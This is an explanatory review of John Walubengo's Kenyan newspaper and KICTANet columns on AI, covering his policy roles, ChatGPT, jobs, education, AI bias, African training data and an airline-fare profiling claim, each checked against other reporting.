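# John Walubengo's newspaper columns on artificial intelligence, jobs and generative AI

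## Who is John Walubengo, and what has he written about AI?

John Walubengo is a Kenyan lecturer and consultant in information and communications technology (ICT) who writes about technology policy for general readers. His columns have appeared in the *Daily Nation*, one of Kenya's main newspapers, and on the website of the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a think tank that works on technology policy with government, companies, universities and civil society. At least eleven of his columns, published from 2018 to 2024, deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those appeared after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

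### Career and public roles

Walubengo teaches in the Faculty of Computing and IT at the Multimedia University of Kenya and was the faculty's founding dean. He has also been IT course director at Strathmore University. According to *John Walubengo*, a speaker's biography for a Kenyan government event in 2022, he has a first degree in mathematics from Kenyatta University and a master's in strategic business IT from the University of Portsmouth, and was then working towards a doctorate at the University of Nairobi. He also has professional certificates in computer networks, data privacy and information systems auditing. He writes about AI as a policy specialist; the biography gives his field as ICT governance, security, policy and strategy, and doesn't mention AI research.

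He has also helped make policy as a member of two government task forces. Joseph Mucheru, then the cabinet secretary for ICT, created the first in February 2018 to study AI and distributed ledgers. A distributed ledger, of which blockchain is the best-known kind, is a database that many parties keep jointly so that none of them can quietly alter a record. CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* profiled the members. Bitange Ndemo, formerly the ministry's permanent secretary, chaired the task force, and the others included managers from the telephone company Safaricom and from IBM's research arm in Africa. Walubengo, who was still dean, joined under the heading of technology, education and industry. Mucheru wanted a fifteen-year plan in five-year steps and expected the first part within three months.

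It took much longer. Ndemo handed over the report on 25 July 2019, according to TokenPost, a cryptocurrency news site, and its recommendations included using blockchain in elections. In a column that KICTANet posted in January 2023, Walubengo wrote that Kenya had launched its blockchain strategy "with much fanfare in 2019 and then went deadly quiet".

The second task force dealt with personal data. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and Technology set it up on 11 May 2018, according to its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Privacy and Data Protection Policy* (2018). Mucheru later extended its term by six months from 15 September 2018, in a notice that the Kenya Gazette (2019) printed. In the Nation's *Data protection Act*, a column offering Kenya's experience to other African countries, Walubengo wrote that a data protection bill had sat in parliament for over ten years with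 little progress, and that the minister picked twelve people to restart the process. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 2019. When Walubengo later quotes the Act's clause on automated decisions, he is quoting a law he helped lay the groundwork for. He was not on the separate task force that the ministry later set up to work on the Act's regulations, judging by the list of members in KICTANet's *Taskforce on the Development of the Data Protection, General Regulations*.

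KICTANet posts columns by Walubengo, who is also involved in the network's work. June Okal's report on one of the annual Kenya Internet Governance Forums thanks him as one of nine people on KICTANet's steering team, and in November 2023 he moderated the panel at its roundtable on AI policy. He is therefore a participant in the debate over Kenyan AI regulation, with colleagues and past work at stake, and his columns on it are better read as contributions to that debate than as reporting.

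### The column

No record shows when the column began. The earliest trace is a piece, probably from about 2016, on how ICT had made government secrets harder to keep. The site ICT4Democracy reposted it on the same page as its own *Online Civility Will Matter More Than Ever in 2017*. By 2018 the column was weekly, at least according to re:publica's *John Walubengo*, a biography for a technology conference in Accra, which places it in "one of the largest dailies in East and Central Africa". KICTANet carried six of his pieces in just under five weeks, between 27 December 2022 and 30 January 2023, which is consistent with a weekly column.

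Walubengo writes about many subjects besides AI. Between November 2022 and July 2023, he covered the trouble at a large cryptocurrency exchange, the government's affordable housing programme and the return of a national digital identity scheme, and wrote an end-of-year review of Kenyan ICT.

He writes for Kenyans without technical training. In the ChatGPT column, he asks the chatbot to describe itself and prints the reply, then tells readers that such an explanation is "quite meaningless for those not in the profession" and explains ChatGPT in ordinary language. In a 2018 column on blockchain and AI, he asks why "we as a country" should care.

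In many of the columns, Walubengo opens with something local or familiar, explains the technology behind it, and ends by leaving the matter to the reader or the authorities. One column starts with the visitors' books in which guards at office buildings make callers write their personal details. Another, listed by KICTANet under 8 March 2023, starts with the Kisumu County governor's public complaint that an airline had charged him double his usual fare. The endings vary more than the openings. The Nation's *How Artificial Intelligence can change education in Kenya* ends with the question of whether the country's education sector is ready. In the ChatGPT column, Walubengo ends by urging readers to sign up, ask it "any fancy questions" and decide for themselves.

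Walubengo's columns are short and leave little room for evidence. The main example of harm in *The Darkside of Artificial Intelligence* (Walubengo, 2023) is a hiring program that shortlisted ten men out of a thousand applicants for a chief executive's job. He names no company or study, so a reader cannot tell whether the case happened or he made it up to illustrate the point. That is normal in a newspaper column, but his general claims need checking against other people's research before anyone relies on them.

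### The AI columns by date

Most of the dates from 2023 onwards are the dates KICTANet posted the pieces. Four of the titles come from *ARE YOU SCARED?* (Indeje, 2023), a message in which David Indeje, who handles communications for KICTANet, recommended Walubengo's recent writing on AI to the network's mailing list.

| Date | Title or subject | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| March or April 2018 | *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*: the purpose of the new task force, and what the two technologies do | Nation |
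| Undated, probably before ChatGPT | *How Artificial Intelligence can change education in Kenya*: personalised lessons, automated marking, translation | Nation |
| 9 January 2023 | *ChatGPT – What it is and Why You Should Care*: an introduction to the chatbot | KICTANet |
| 17 January 2023 | *AI – What Are The Legal and Ethical Dimensions*: dilemmas of AI, beginning with self-driving cars in 2035 | KICTANet |
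| 22 February 2023 | *The Darkside of Artificial Intelligence*: profiling, echo chambers and biased hiring | KICTANet |
| 8 March 2023 | *AI Driven Profiling Is More Pervasive Than We Think*: profiling, beginning with the Kisumu air fare | KICTANet |
| 21 November 2023 | AI policy, following KICTANet's roundtable | KICTANet |
| 5 March 2024 | The debate over strict regulation of AI | KICTANet |
| 16 April 2024 | AI bias, meaning systematic error by an AI system that disadvantages some groups of people | KICTANet |
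| 30 April 2024 | A further AI column, two weeks after the one on bias | Not established |
| 5 September 2024 | *AI in Banking*: how banks use AI for efficiency, revenue and risk | KICTANet |

Matching the titles to the dates 17 January and 8 March 2023 is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Indeje's four titles run from newest to oldest and match the opening lines of the posts.

### Gaps in the archive

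Only the first two columns in the table definitely ran in the Nation. Both end with the newspaper's usual author note, which describes Walubengo as a lecturer at the Multimedia University. The KICTANet versions of the ChatGPT and "Darkside" pieces end with "ICT Lecturer and Consultant" and do not credit the newspaper. Indeje introduced the four early 2023 pieces as work Walubengo had done "For KICTANet". Some or all of the later texts may also have run in the Nation, since he wrote for it regularly, but calling them Nation columns would be a guess without further proof.

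The Nation's author page, *John Walubengo*, describes him as a "regular blogger on topical ICT issues". A copy of that page on a sister site of the Nation has a heading for his latest articles but lists none.

KICTANet's dates also need some care. Walubengo opens the ChatGPT piece, posted on 9 January 2023, by saying that the chatbot has consumed the technology industry for the past three weeks, but OpenAI had released it on 30 November, almost six weeks before the posting. He may have been counting from when Kenyans began to notice it, or he may have written the piece before Christmas (one of his suggested uses is a Christmas sermon) and KICTANet may have posted it late. A few weeks' difference matters little for his opinions, but it would matter to anyone trying to establish whether he responded to a particular event or wrote before it.

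The list of Walubengo's AI columns is incomplete, so it cannot show what he didn't write about. It has no AI columns between March and November 2023, although he was still writing then, and KICTANet posted his piece on housing in July. He may have lost interest in AI during those months, or the list may be missing columns. No AI column by him from 2025 or 2026 has been found, and the AI articles that KICTANet posted in March 2025 are by George Musumba and Neema Mujesia, but this does not show that he stopped writing about AI. The number of listed columns per year also cannot show whether his concern rose or fell.

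### Training data and generative AI

In the Nation's *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*, Walubengo defines AI as "any system that acts like humans", with examples ranging from chess computers to the map on a phone. This broad definition covers both programs whose rules people wrote by hand and programs that learned from examples, but nearly everything he says about AI's benefits and dangers concerns the second kind.

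Training data are the examples from which such a system learns. In 2018, Walubengo gave the example of a program that compares a patient's chest X-ray with thousands of earlier ones and finds a disease that an expert radiologist would have missed. To build such a program, developers collect X-rays and attach a diagnosis to each. Tagging or sorting examples in this way is called data labelling, and companies pay large numbers of people to do it. The program calculates a diagnosis from an X-ray using a very large set of adjustable numbers. If the answer is wrong, the training software shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. After many repetitions, the numbers capture a link between features of the image and the disease, even though no programmer wrote it down. The finished system can then produce a diagnosis for a new X-ray.

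The system therefore reproduces the faults in its examples. If most of the X-rays came from one hospital or one group of patients, the program may do badly on everybody else. Walubengo wrote as early as 2018 that AI decisions "are only as good as the quality of the dataset", and that a faulty dataset in medicine could kill. His proposed remedy, storing critical datasets on a blockchain, was weaker. It would make records hard to tamper with after entry, but it would not correct a diagnosis that was wrong when entered or add Kenyan patients to a dataset that had too few.

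A recommender system, software that predicts what a person will want and chooses what to show them, uses the same kind of learning. Its examples are the past purchases, clicks and likes of that person and thousands of others.

Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing material. Walubengo's most frequent example is ChatGPT, which was trained on text that included websites, books and articles, according to Webwise's *Explained*, an Irish guide to internet safety. In training, the system receives a stretch of text, predicts the next word or piece of a word, and has its numbers adjusted according to what actually came next. To answer a question, it repeats the prediction, adding each new piece to the text before predicting the next. OpenAI also paid people to write and rank sample answers, so that the chatbot would reply helpfully instead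 of just continuing the user's sentence.

In *ChatGPT*, Walubengo explains this briefly and fairly. He calls the chatbot's output a "predictive answer" based on statistical analysis of a large body of text, and contrasts it with Google's search engine, which lists pages that already exist. His description of ChatGPT as "the next-generation Google search" is less apt. A search engine of that time led readers to a page whose author they could judge, while the early ChatGPT composed an answer with no visible source. Since then, search engines have begun to write answers, and chatbots to search the web. He also says that ChatGPT can "understand" context, mood and ethics, and refers to it as "she", which goes further than his own account of statistical prediction supports. A program's ability to match the tone of a question doesn't settle whether it understands anything.

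Walubengo warns that some of ChatGPT's answers are "outright wrong", and his column contains one. The chatbot's description of itself, which he printed without correction, equates ChatGPT with GPT-3. GPT-3 was an OpenAI model from 2020, and ChatGPT ran on a later one.

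## What does he expect AI to do to jobs, classrooms and the media?

Walubengo mostly expects AI to help people who already have skilled work, or to do work for which Kenya has too few people. No column of his devoted to automation and employment has turned up, from either before or after ChatGPT, so his views on jobs come from remarks in columns about other subjects. He doesn't predict job losses in any of those remarks. His one clear worry about employment is the kind of work the AI industry sends to Kenya.

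### Skilled work

The chest X-ray program in his 2018 column for the Nation is also an example of how AI could affect jobs. He pointed out that rural areas have few radiologists, so AI could give them a high-quality service from a distance. Nobody would lose a job at a clinic that has no radiologist, but a city hospital with several could buy the same program, and he didn't consider what would happen to its radiologists. The Standard's *'Disrespected' jobs not at risk of invasion by artificial intelligence* includes radiologists, lawyers and software developers among the Kenyans who wonder whether AI has invalidated their years of study, but their anxiety isn't evidence of lost jobs.

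By January 2023, Walubengo was listing many more things AI could do. He wrote that a reader could ask ChatGPT for a small computer program, a newspaper article about Kenyan politics, a marketing plan for a supermarket or a church sermon, and the result would need "little or no time to clean up". He concluded that the tool would help professionals in every sector to simplify their work. But a supermarket owner might also stop paying someone to write the marketing plan. Whether faster work leads to more work or fewer workers depends on how much more of it customers want once the price falls, which he did not discuss. One reader did raise the possibility of losing work to AI, commenting under the column that they chose to view it as a tool to simplify work "rather than taking over my work".

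His advice to workers is therefore short: try the tool. For government he has questions, most of them in his column of November 2023.

### Data labelling and the higher levels

That column followed KICTANet's roundtable on AI policy. Walubengo explained that data labelling often goes to developing countries because it takes so much labour. He called it "a useful source of digital employment for the youth", but also entry-level work "with its many labour-related challenges", which he didn't specify. He then asked how Kenya could train people for the higher levels of the industry and find them work there.

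The levels differ partly in skill and partly in ownership. Someone who marks pedestrians in street photographs earns a wage for the task, while the company that trains a driving system on those photographs can sell the system for years.

Walubengo did not answer his own question, but he named one obstacle earlier in the same column. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, which Kenya will keep buying from richer countries, at what he said was a relatively higher price for local developers. Kenyan engineers with all the necessary skills would still face that cost, so better education for engineers would not be enough. He left the response to this cost as "an area for further discussion".

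Others in Kenya have been more hopeful about workers moving up to better jobs. In The Standard's *How artificial intelligence is shaping youth employability across the globe*, a writer who had worked at Sama Kenya, a data-labelling company, described training many young people for jobs "from data annotation to quality assurance". Moving from annotation to quality assurance is a real promotion, but a quality checker still prepares data for somebody else's model. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, came closer to Walubengo's concern in an interview reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). He wanted skilled people who also "build stuff", so that their skills turn into products and services with economic value.

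There has been some progress on both training and computers. Kihaki (2025) reported in *Universities urged to embrace AI training* that Mount Kenya University unveiled a humanoid robot for teaching and research in November 2025, amid calls for universities to speed up their AI courses. Kajilwa (2026) reported in *Will Kenyan workers survive AI jobs onslaught?* that Mitsumi Distribution, a technology company that operates across Africa, was considering a local AI data centre, costing 260 million shillings (about $2 million), to introduce young people to software development. If built, it might give students somewhere to practise, but the sum is very small by the standards of the AI industry.

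### Banks

In his September 2024 column on banking, Walubengo argued that AI had become essential to efficiency, revenue and the management of risk. He gave four uses:

- **Keeping customers.** Banks lend out what their depositors bring in, so a bank that loses depositors can lend less. A model looks for behaviour that usually comes before a customer leaves, and the bank makes that customer an offer in time.
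- **Selling more to existing customers.** The model might pick out someone who always pays the mortgage on time as a good prospect for a home-improvement loan.
- **Forecasting.** A bank can estimate how many customers will renew their fixed deposits, how much cash it needs for withdrawals and how many people will ask for loans.
- **Finding likely buyers.** Instead of advertising a new loan to everyone, the bank uses salaries, credit scores and past transactions to choose, say, the fifty customers most likely to take it.

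He says little about bank staff. He mentions sales teams once, as the people who will approach those fifty customers, and says that any bank without a data science team is "playing a losing game", but he doesn't mention tellers, clerks or loan officers. His last example does affect sales work, because a good list of fifty names could help a team sell more loans or a smaller team sell the same number. The column reads as advice to bank managers, who would be interested in either outcome.

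A manager at Absa, a large African bank, was more direct about routine work. *How AI is redefining Kenya's banking sector*, the manager's article in The Standard, listed automating data entry and compliance checks, which people do now, among AI's uses. It also named the need for a skilled workforce as a challenge, the same point Walubengo made about data scientists.

### The first ChatGPT column

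In his column of 9 January 2023, Walubengo asked what ChatGPT is, what it can and cannot do, and why anyone should care.

He put the first question to the chatbot, whose reply mentioned translating, summarising, answering questions and writing text. After comparing it with Google, he told readers that the wording of a question affects the "flavour" of the answer. He then wrote that ChatGPT could discuss science, politics, religion or economics, and could work in Swahili and French as well as English. He seems to have been most interested in its ability to write a program for a simple task in whichever computer language the user preferred.

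Walubengo turned to objections after describing ChatGPT's benefits. He wrote that some academics thought it helped students hand in work without effort, some places had banned it from school networks, and some people had found wrong answers. He attributed all three objections to others but vouched for the benefits himself. He then called ChatGPT "a new dawn" and invited readers to try it.

This is a slight test of the chatbot. He printed only one answer, on a subject most readers could not check, and it confused ChatGPT with GPT-3. He printed none of the code, poems or sermons, so readers had to take their quality on trust. A question about Kenyan politics would have been more useful, because his readers could have spotted mistakes. Still, he was sensible to advise readers to try ChatGPT in January 2023, when few of them could have had much experience of it. He also passed on other people's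 warning not to treat its answers as gospel truth. A week later he turned to AI's legal and ethical problems.

When Walubengo wrote about AI simplifying work, he had in mind a professional who asks for a draft, tidies it up and remains in charge of the job. In July 2026 Mitesh Shah, Mitsumi's managing director, told Kajilwa that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps themselves) can search for the cheapest flight, book it, charge the customer's card and email the ticket. That leaves a travel agent with less to tidy up. Shah nevertheless expects firms to move staff to other work rather than dismiss them.

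### Students and teachers

Walubengo's earlier column on education was almost entirely about how AI could help. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote about the problem of plagiarism, which he said universities treat as "a capital crime". He reported the bans without saying whether he agreed with them. Although he is a lecturer, he also didn't say what he would do if his own students used the chatbot for an assignment.

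Kenyan lecturers have since run into the problem he described. At Egerton University, Nyamira Enoch told the Nation that assignments had begun to look more polished than students' usual work. Wycliffe Osabwa of Alupe University raised a similar concern in July 2025 about suspiciously flawless assignments, according to *AI not cheating partner, but ally in modern learning*, a reply in People Daily that accepted the concern as valid. In October 2025, Peter Kagwanja, another Kenyan professor, complained on television that students could now generate a doctoral thesis in hours, according to People Daily's *Kagwanja raises alarm over university students’ reliance on ChatGPT*.

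Students have a different complaint, which Walubengo did not foresee. Some do the work themselves and then cannot prove it. The Nation's *A new headache for honest students* quotes one who said that some lecturers assume everyone has copied from the internet, even when an assignment has proper references and diagrams. This student wanted a way to verify suspicions, "not just guesswork", and training for lecturers, some of whom could not use the plagiarism checker Turnitin properly. Both complaints arise because a lecturer who can judge only the finished essay has little to go on except its polish, and good students write polished essays too. Banning the chatbot on school networks would not help much, since students can use it on their phones.

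AI has also brought benefits that resemble the ones he promised. A former student told the Nation that AI had lowered the cost of learning materials and made research easier for people with little access to them. Schoolteachers use it too. The Nation advertised a teacher's account of how ChatGPT "forever changed how I teach" next to Igadwah's *As technology evolves, universities embrace artificial intelligence*, and said that many teachers struggle with subjects they never trained in. As in the example of the rural radiologist, AI may ease a shortage of trained people. The risk is also similar, because a teacher who doesn't know the subject is less likely to notice a wrong answer.

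These are individual accounts, so they cannot show whether students learn more or less. In the Nation's *Varsity students on how to use AI in assignments*, many students said that the real skill now includes knowing how to command AI tools. They may be right about the jobs they will apply for, but a university can't use that skill to judge what they know about a subject such as chemistry.

ChatGPT also took work from some Kenyans who write students' assignments for a fee, a group Walubengo didn't mention. Yusuf reported in *AI Poses New Threat to Integrity of Kenyan University Students’ Work* that some of them said AI tools were cutting into their business. This is an early Kenyan example of ChatGPT replacing paid writers, using the same ability that Walubengo recommended to professionals.

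### Journalism, credit and payment

Walubengo has said little about journalism as a job, apart from listing a political article among the things ChatGPT could draft. In the November 2023 column, he raised the question of originality in media, education, film and art, and asked "who should be credited and compensated for AI-assisted works", but gave no answer.

In his discussion of data, he had also asked whether the material that AI companies collect is under copyright and whether its owners should get a fairer share of the value. The owners' claim is separate from that of people who make things with AI. Suppose a designer makes a poster with an AI system that learned from a Kenyan photographer's pictures. The designer may want credit and a fee for the poster, and the photographer may want payment for the pictures. A rule that gives the designer full rights in the poster does not help the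 photographer. Walubengo raised both claims in one column but did not connect them.

The Media Council of Kenya has since dealt with part of this. Under its guidelines, people remain accountable for everything a newsroom publishes, and content made entirely by AI amounts to plagiarism, as Bwire (2025) explained in *Artificial intelligence is an enabler of press freedom and information integrity*. Journalists may still use AI to find ideas, translate, transcribe and check facts. The case Walubengo described in 2023, in which ChatGPT writes a complete article and a journalist cleans it up in a few minutes, is harder to judge because the result is no longer entirely AI's work but is hardly all the journalist's own.

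Michael Ollinga, an editor at the Kenyan news site Tuko, told The Standard that monitoring tools there flag articles written entirely by AI. He also reminds reporters to interview experts for fresh views, which a chatbot cannot supply by rearranging old text. Phyian Karinge, who founded a Kenyan technology media start-up, thought most journalists had little to fear, but told the Reuters Institute for *How journalists and newsroom managers in Africa should think about the rise* that anyone whose newsroom work is mainly repetitive "should be concerned".

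### Does technology create more jobs than it destroys?

Bitange Ndemo, who chaired the AI and blockchain task force on which Walubengo sat, thinks technology should not be blamed for unemployment. A month after handing over the task force's report, Ndemo (2019), in *Kenya*, argued that technology shifts jobs rather than eliminating them, and that any unemployment it causes is temporary. New investment creates work, and so does running the new system. When mobile money arrived, people feared for post office jobs, but the service needed agents all over the country and created more jobs than it eliminated. Banks that invested in technology became more efficient and profitable, which gave them a reason to expand and hire.

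Walubengo has not argued the opposite, so the two disagree less than it may seem. Ndemo is concerned with the number of jobs, and Walubengo, in the passage on data labelling, with their level. Labelling supports Ndemo's case, since it exists only because of AI. But mobile money jobs had to be in Kenya because agents who take and hand out cash must be near their customers, whereas a company can send labelling to any country with an internet connection and low wages.

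Official figures partly support Ndemo. According to the national statistics that Kajilwa quotes, formal employment in information and communication rose from 132,100 in 2021 to 149,900 in 2024, and the 2026 Economic Survey puts it at 150,500. But growth has nearly stopped. The sector added 8,400 jobs in 2022, 5,100 in 2023, 4,300 in 2024 and only 600 in the latest figure. Employers using AI instead of hiring could explain the slowdown, but so could a weak market, and it began when ChatGPT had only just been released. The figures also leave out informal work, such as writing other people's essays.

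Tea is harder to reconcile with Ndemo's argument. Harvesting machines have replaced pickers on a large scale, each doing the work of more than a hundred, though they are not the kind of AI Walubengo writes about. In 2023 the plantation workers' union told The Fuller Project, for *Women workers at high risk from automation*, that 30,000 women had lost their jobs to automation in five years. The union was in dispute with the employers, so its figure needs some caution. One picker who kept her job said her income had fallen from $150 to $80 a month. That May, residents of Kericho burned nine machines, and two people died in the clash.

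Running the machines did create jobs, as Ndemo's argument implies. The industry's collective agreement was supposed to give those jobs to existing workers, but union leaders said the multinational companies had "flatly refused" to carry it out. Rose Nyunja, whose employer dismissed her in 2020 after 26 years, now sells vegetables on the street and can hardly pay her rent. Because she is working, a simple count of people with work would show no loss. The Fuller Project later reported that Apollo Kiarii, who heads the growers' association, called mechanisation "vital" to the industry's survival. If he is right, the estates would eventually have lost jobs even without the machines, though that would not make Nyunja's unemployment temporary in any sense that helped her.

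Thigo has offered a newer version of the optimistic case, in which the world gains 170 million jobs by 2030 and loses 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. These are World Economic Forum projections, as allAfrica notes, and they cover other structural changes besides AI. The worldwide total does not show whether Kenya will get its share. Thigo also warned that people who fail to combine their jobs with AI "will be displaced".

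The evidence so far supports Ndemo's view that new technology can add jobs in Kenya, but Walubengo's question about the level of those jobs is more useful. He asked it only about the AI industry, but it also applies to bank clerks and tea pickers. It also raises the question of who should pay to retrain workers. Karen Nyamu, the senator behind Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026, told Kajilwa that institutions where AI may replace people should provide for reskilling. Boniface Asiligwa, who heads the Kenyan branch of a professional body for information systems auditors, replied with the example of a firm that automates the work of a thousand clerks to save money. He asked why the firm would adopt AI at all if it then had to find other work for all of them.

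## How does he think AI can treat Africans unfairly or mislead Kenyan voters?

Walubengo puts most of the blame for unfair AI on its training data. In two April 2024 columns, he argued that AI systems pick up existing prejudice from this data and serve Africans badly because so little of the data comes from Africa. His warnings about voters being misled are briefer. They appear in columns on other subjects and concern software that decides what each person sees.

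### How an AI system becomes biased

Walubengo's column *AI biases* (16 April 2024) described three sources of AI bias. He used "data bias" for training data that leave people out. An airport security system trained mainly on pictures of white people could wrongly flag more black passengers. He used "algorithm bias" for data that record past injustice. A recruitment tool that learned from years of hiring men for top jobs could go on choosing men. He used "confirmation bias" for the prejudices of developers. A developer who privately thinks young people are bad at repaying loans might unintentionally give an applicant's age too much weight.

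"Algorithm bias" is an odd name for a fault in the data, and other writers often reserve it for faults in a program's design. But the distinction between missing data and unjust data is useful because the two need different remedies. More photographs of black passengers should help the airport system, while more records of biased hiring would only reinforce the recruitment tool's bias.

In one of his examples of data bias, Walubengo confuses a flaw in the data with a choice about what the program should show. The program draws a man when someone asks for a surgeon, because it learned from more pictures of male surgeons. If most surgeons are men, a perfectly representative set of pictures would have the same effect. Even with more data, someone would still have to decide whether the program should copy the profession as it is.

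He recommends representative data, regular audits, openness about how a system reaches its decisions, and ethical guidelines. He reports one success, a predictive policing tool that developers changed to ignore data reflecting where officers patrolled rather than where crimes happened. He doesn't name the tool or the police force.

He also doesn't name the American parole software that, he says, favoured white prisoners because it had learned from biased parole decisions. The closest well-known case is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. This gap supports Walubengo's concern more than his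 explanation, because COMPAS scored newly arrested people, not prisoners seeking parole, and forecast new offences instead of imitating parole boards.

The COMPAS dispute also shows why an audit may not settle an argument about fairness. The maker of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, and both sides could be right. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A program marks 50 people in group A as dangerous, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. Its warnings are right 60% of the time in both groups. But it wrongly marks 40% of the people in group A who won't reoffend (20 of 50), and 10% of those in group B (8 of 80). An auditor has to choose which of these rates should be equal, and Walubengo doesn't discuss that choice.

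### Too few examples from Africa

In *Africa Left Behind*, a column of 30 April 2024, Walubengo wrote that AI systems often cannot handle African environments, languages and customs because most of their training data come from North America, Europe and Asia. He gave five examples but no figures.

| Example | What goes wrong | How he presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diagnosis | A system that learned mainly from white patients misdiagnoses diseases on darker skin | An imagined system, which he says will "inevitably underperform" |
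| Speech recognition | Customer service programs and voice assistants cope badly with African accents and languages | As a fact, without a product or test |
| Google Maps | The voice reads African road names in an English or French accent | As common experience |
| School software | A program fails to recognise a pupil's dialect in a spoken answer and marks the pupil down | As a possibility |
| Credit scoring | A global tool looks for card payments and misses M-PESA, Kenya's main mobile money service | As a possibility |

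He cites no study or reported case for any of these examples. Google Maps is the only AI product he names. Any reader with a phone could check whether it mispronounces road names, but that error does much less harm than failing to detect a disease.

*Ethical AI Development in Kenya* (2025), a report from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University, supports his general point about data. It says Kenyan developers have often relied on global tools and datasets because good local data are lacking. This makes the problem a little worse than Walubengo suggests, because he writes about global systems that fail local users, but an app from a Nairobi company may have the same faults if the company built it on the same foreign data.

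Skin diagnosis is the best supported of his examples. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three AI systems on 656 photographs of laboratory-confirmed skin conditions. All three did worse on dark skin than on light skin. When the researchers trained systems further on the varied photographs, the gap closed, as Walubengo would expect. However, the patients were in the United States, so the test did not cover the diseases or clinic cameras found in rural Kenya. Newer systems may also do better.

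The credit example is weaker. A foreign tool that looks only for card payments could misjudge a Kenyan trader who does all her business by phone, but Kenyan lenders dealt with this problem long before he wrote. M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched in 2012, used customers' phone and M-PESA records to decide how much to lend them. People who seldom use mobile money, who may be poorer or live further from town, would still have little to show such a lender. A rule about including African data would not help them, because Kenyan data include little about them too. A borrower turned down by software alone may have a legal remedy, since the *AI Guidance Note* (2026) from ODPC, Kenya's data protection regulator, covers the right not to be subject to automated decisions.

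The one objection Walubengo reports to including African data is its cost. He writes that the objectors consider including it "more convenient and cost-effective", but he evidently means the opposite, because he then lists their reasons for finding it hard. They say collectors would face legal and practical obstacles that differ from country to country, and would then have to make all the data fit together. Supporters answer that the long-term benefits far outweigh these difficulties. Walubengo agrees with them but doesn't estimate the cost or the benefit.

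As remedies, he proposes that African companies and research institutions collect local datasets and make them available, that international developers work with African partners, and that governments make it easier to share data while protecting privacy. The last of these is part of his wider proposals on regulation.

Researchers have since collected data locally on a fairly large scale. In 2025 the African Next Voices project, with teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, reported recording about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages with a $2.2 million grant from the US-based Gates Foundation. That is a small sum for an AI company, so cost alone is a poor excuse for ignoring large African languages, though a better one for ignoring languages with few speakers. The work will still need other funding when no donor is interested. *Strengthening Kenya's data ecosystem for AI* (2026),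 from the mobile operators' association GSMA, takes small businesses and public services as its use cases, and both could give Kenyan organisations a reason to pay for the work.

Walubengo's two April columns would have been stronger as one. Local data, like foreign data, can lead to unfair results, as his own account of biased hiring implies. A recruitment tool trained on data from Kenyan companies would recognise Kenyan job titles and universities but could still favour men.

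### The governor's air fare

Two weeks after his February 2023 column on the "dark side" of AI, Walubengo returned to profiling, in which software uses data about people to predict what they will do. *AI Driven Profiling Is More Pervasive Than We Think* (Walubengo, 2023) opens with the Kisumu governor's complaint about paying double for a flight from Nairobi. The connection with AI comes from the title, so he presumably meant the fare as an example of profiling. Neither the title nor the opening explains how the airline's software could have identified the governor or estimated what he would pay.

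Walubengo wrote in the February column that recommender systems can predict what a customer needs "before searching". In principle, a seller could use the same sort of prediction to set a price. A University of Colorado article on AI and air fares (CU Boulder, 2025) gave the example of a flight that normally costs $100. If an AI system calculated that one traveller would pay $200, the airline might ask for that, while offering a more careful shopper the same flight for $80.

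The governor, Anyang' Nyong'o, flew with Safarilink on 3 February 2023. In a statement in Capital Business' *Governor Nyong'o protests high domestic flight charges* (2023), he said the airline had asked 19,000 shillings for a one-way ticket that usually cost between 5,500 and 7,000. This is about three times the usual price, so Walubengo's "double" was too low. Nyong'o called it a "rip-off" and told county staff to stop using the airline. The county had paid for the ticket, according to Nation's *Stop whining, Safarilink tells off Nyong'o over Sh19, 000 ticket price complaint* (2023).

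Safarilink replied that its fares to Kisumu ran from 5,500 to 19,000 shillings and rose as the flight approached. It said the governor's ticket was booked on its website the evening before the flight, at a fare based on the last available seat. Etyang (2023), in *Safarilink airline explains Sh19,000 ticket after Nyong'o uproar*, also reported the airline's claim that other airlines had charged more that day. Safarilink had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it fits Nyong'o's own statement that he telephoned his secretary the evening before the flight and learned that the airline was asking for 19,000 shillings.

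The case therefore doesn't show AI profiling. Airlines commonly sell the seats on a plane in batches at rising prices, so anyone who buys after the cheaper batches have sold out pays the top fare. Simple rules can do this without AI. Two customers seeing different prices for the same seat at the same moment would be evidence of profiling, but Nyong'o was comparing his fare with what he had paid on other days.

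Fares on the Nairobi-Kisumu route rose again in October 2025, when thousands of people travelled to western Kenya for the burial of Raila Odinga, the former prime minister. The Eastleigh Voice's *Flight fares soar on Nairobi-Kisumu route ahead of Raila Odinga's burial* found one-way tickets at 18,000 to 23,000 shillings, up from the usual 8,000 to 10,000. The airlines could charge that much without knowing anything about individual mourners. Safarilink denied a politician's claim that it was charging 93,000 shillings and said its fares normally range from 5,000 to 12,000, depending on demand and booking time, according to allAfrica's *Safarilink Denies Claims of Fare Hikes On Nairobi-Kisumu Route* (2025).

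Kenya Airways later announced, in May 2026, that it would use an AI pricing platform called Jupiter 5.0, though not in the way the column's title suggests. HapaKenya's *How Kenya Airways is using AI to offer competitive ticket pricing* (2026) reports that staff can simulate the effect of a new fare before introducing it, and that the airline promises prices that follow the market in real time. This is a faster way of responding to demand, which isn't the same as judging each passenger.

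Airlines have also recently become able to base prices on who a customer is, especially when the customer books directly, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether they do so. When an employee of the American airline JetBlue gave a customer the impression on social media that browsing data affected fares, the company called the reply incorrect and told Fortune (2026) that it did not use personal information to set fares. A traveller in the governor's position cannot easily check such a denial, and this difficulty supports Walubengo's concern better than the governor's ticket does.

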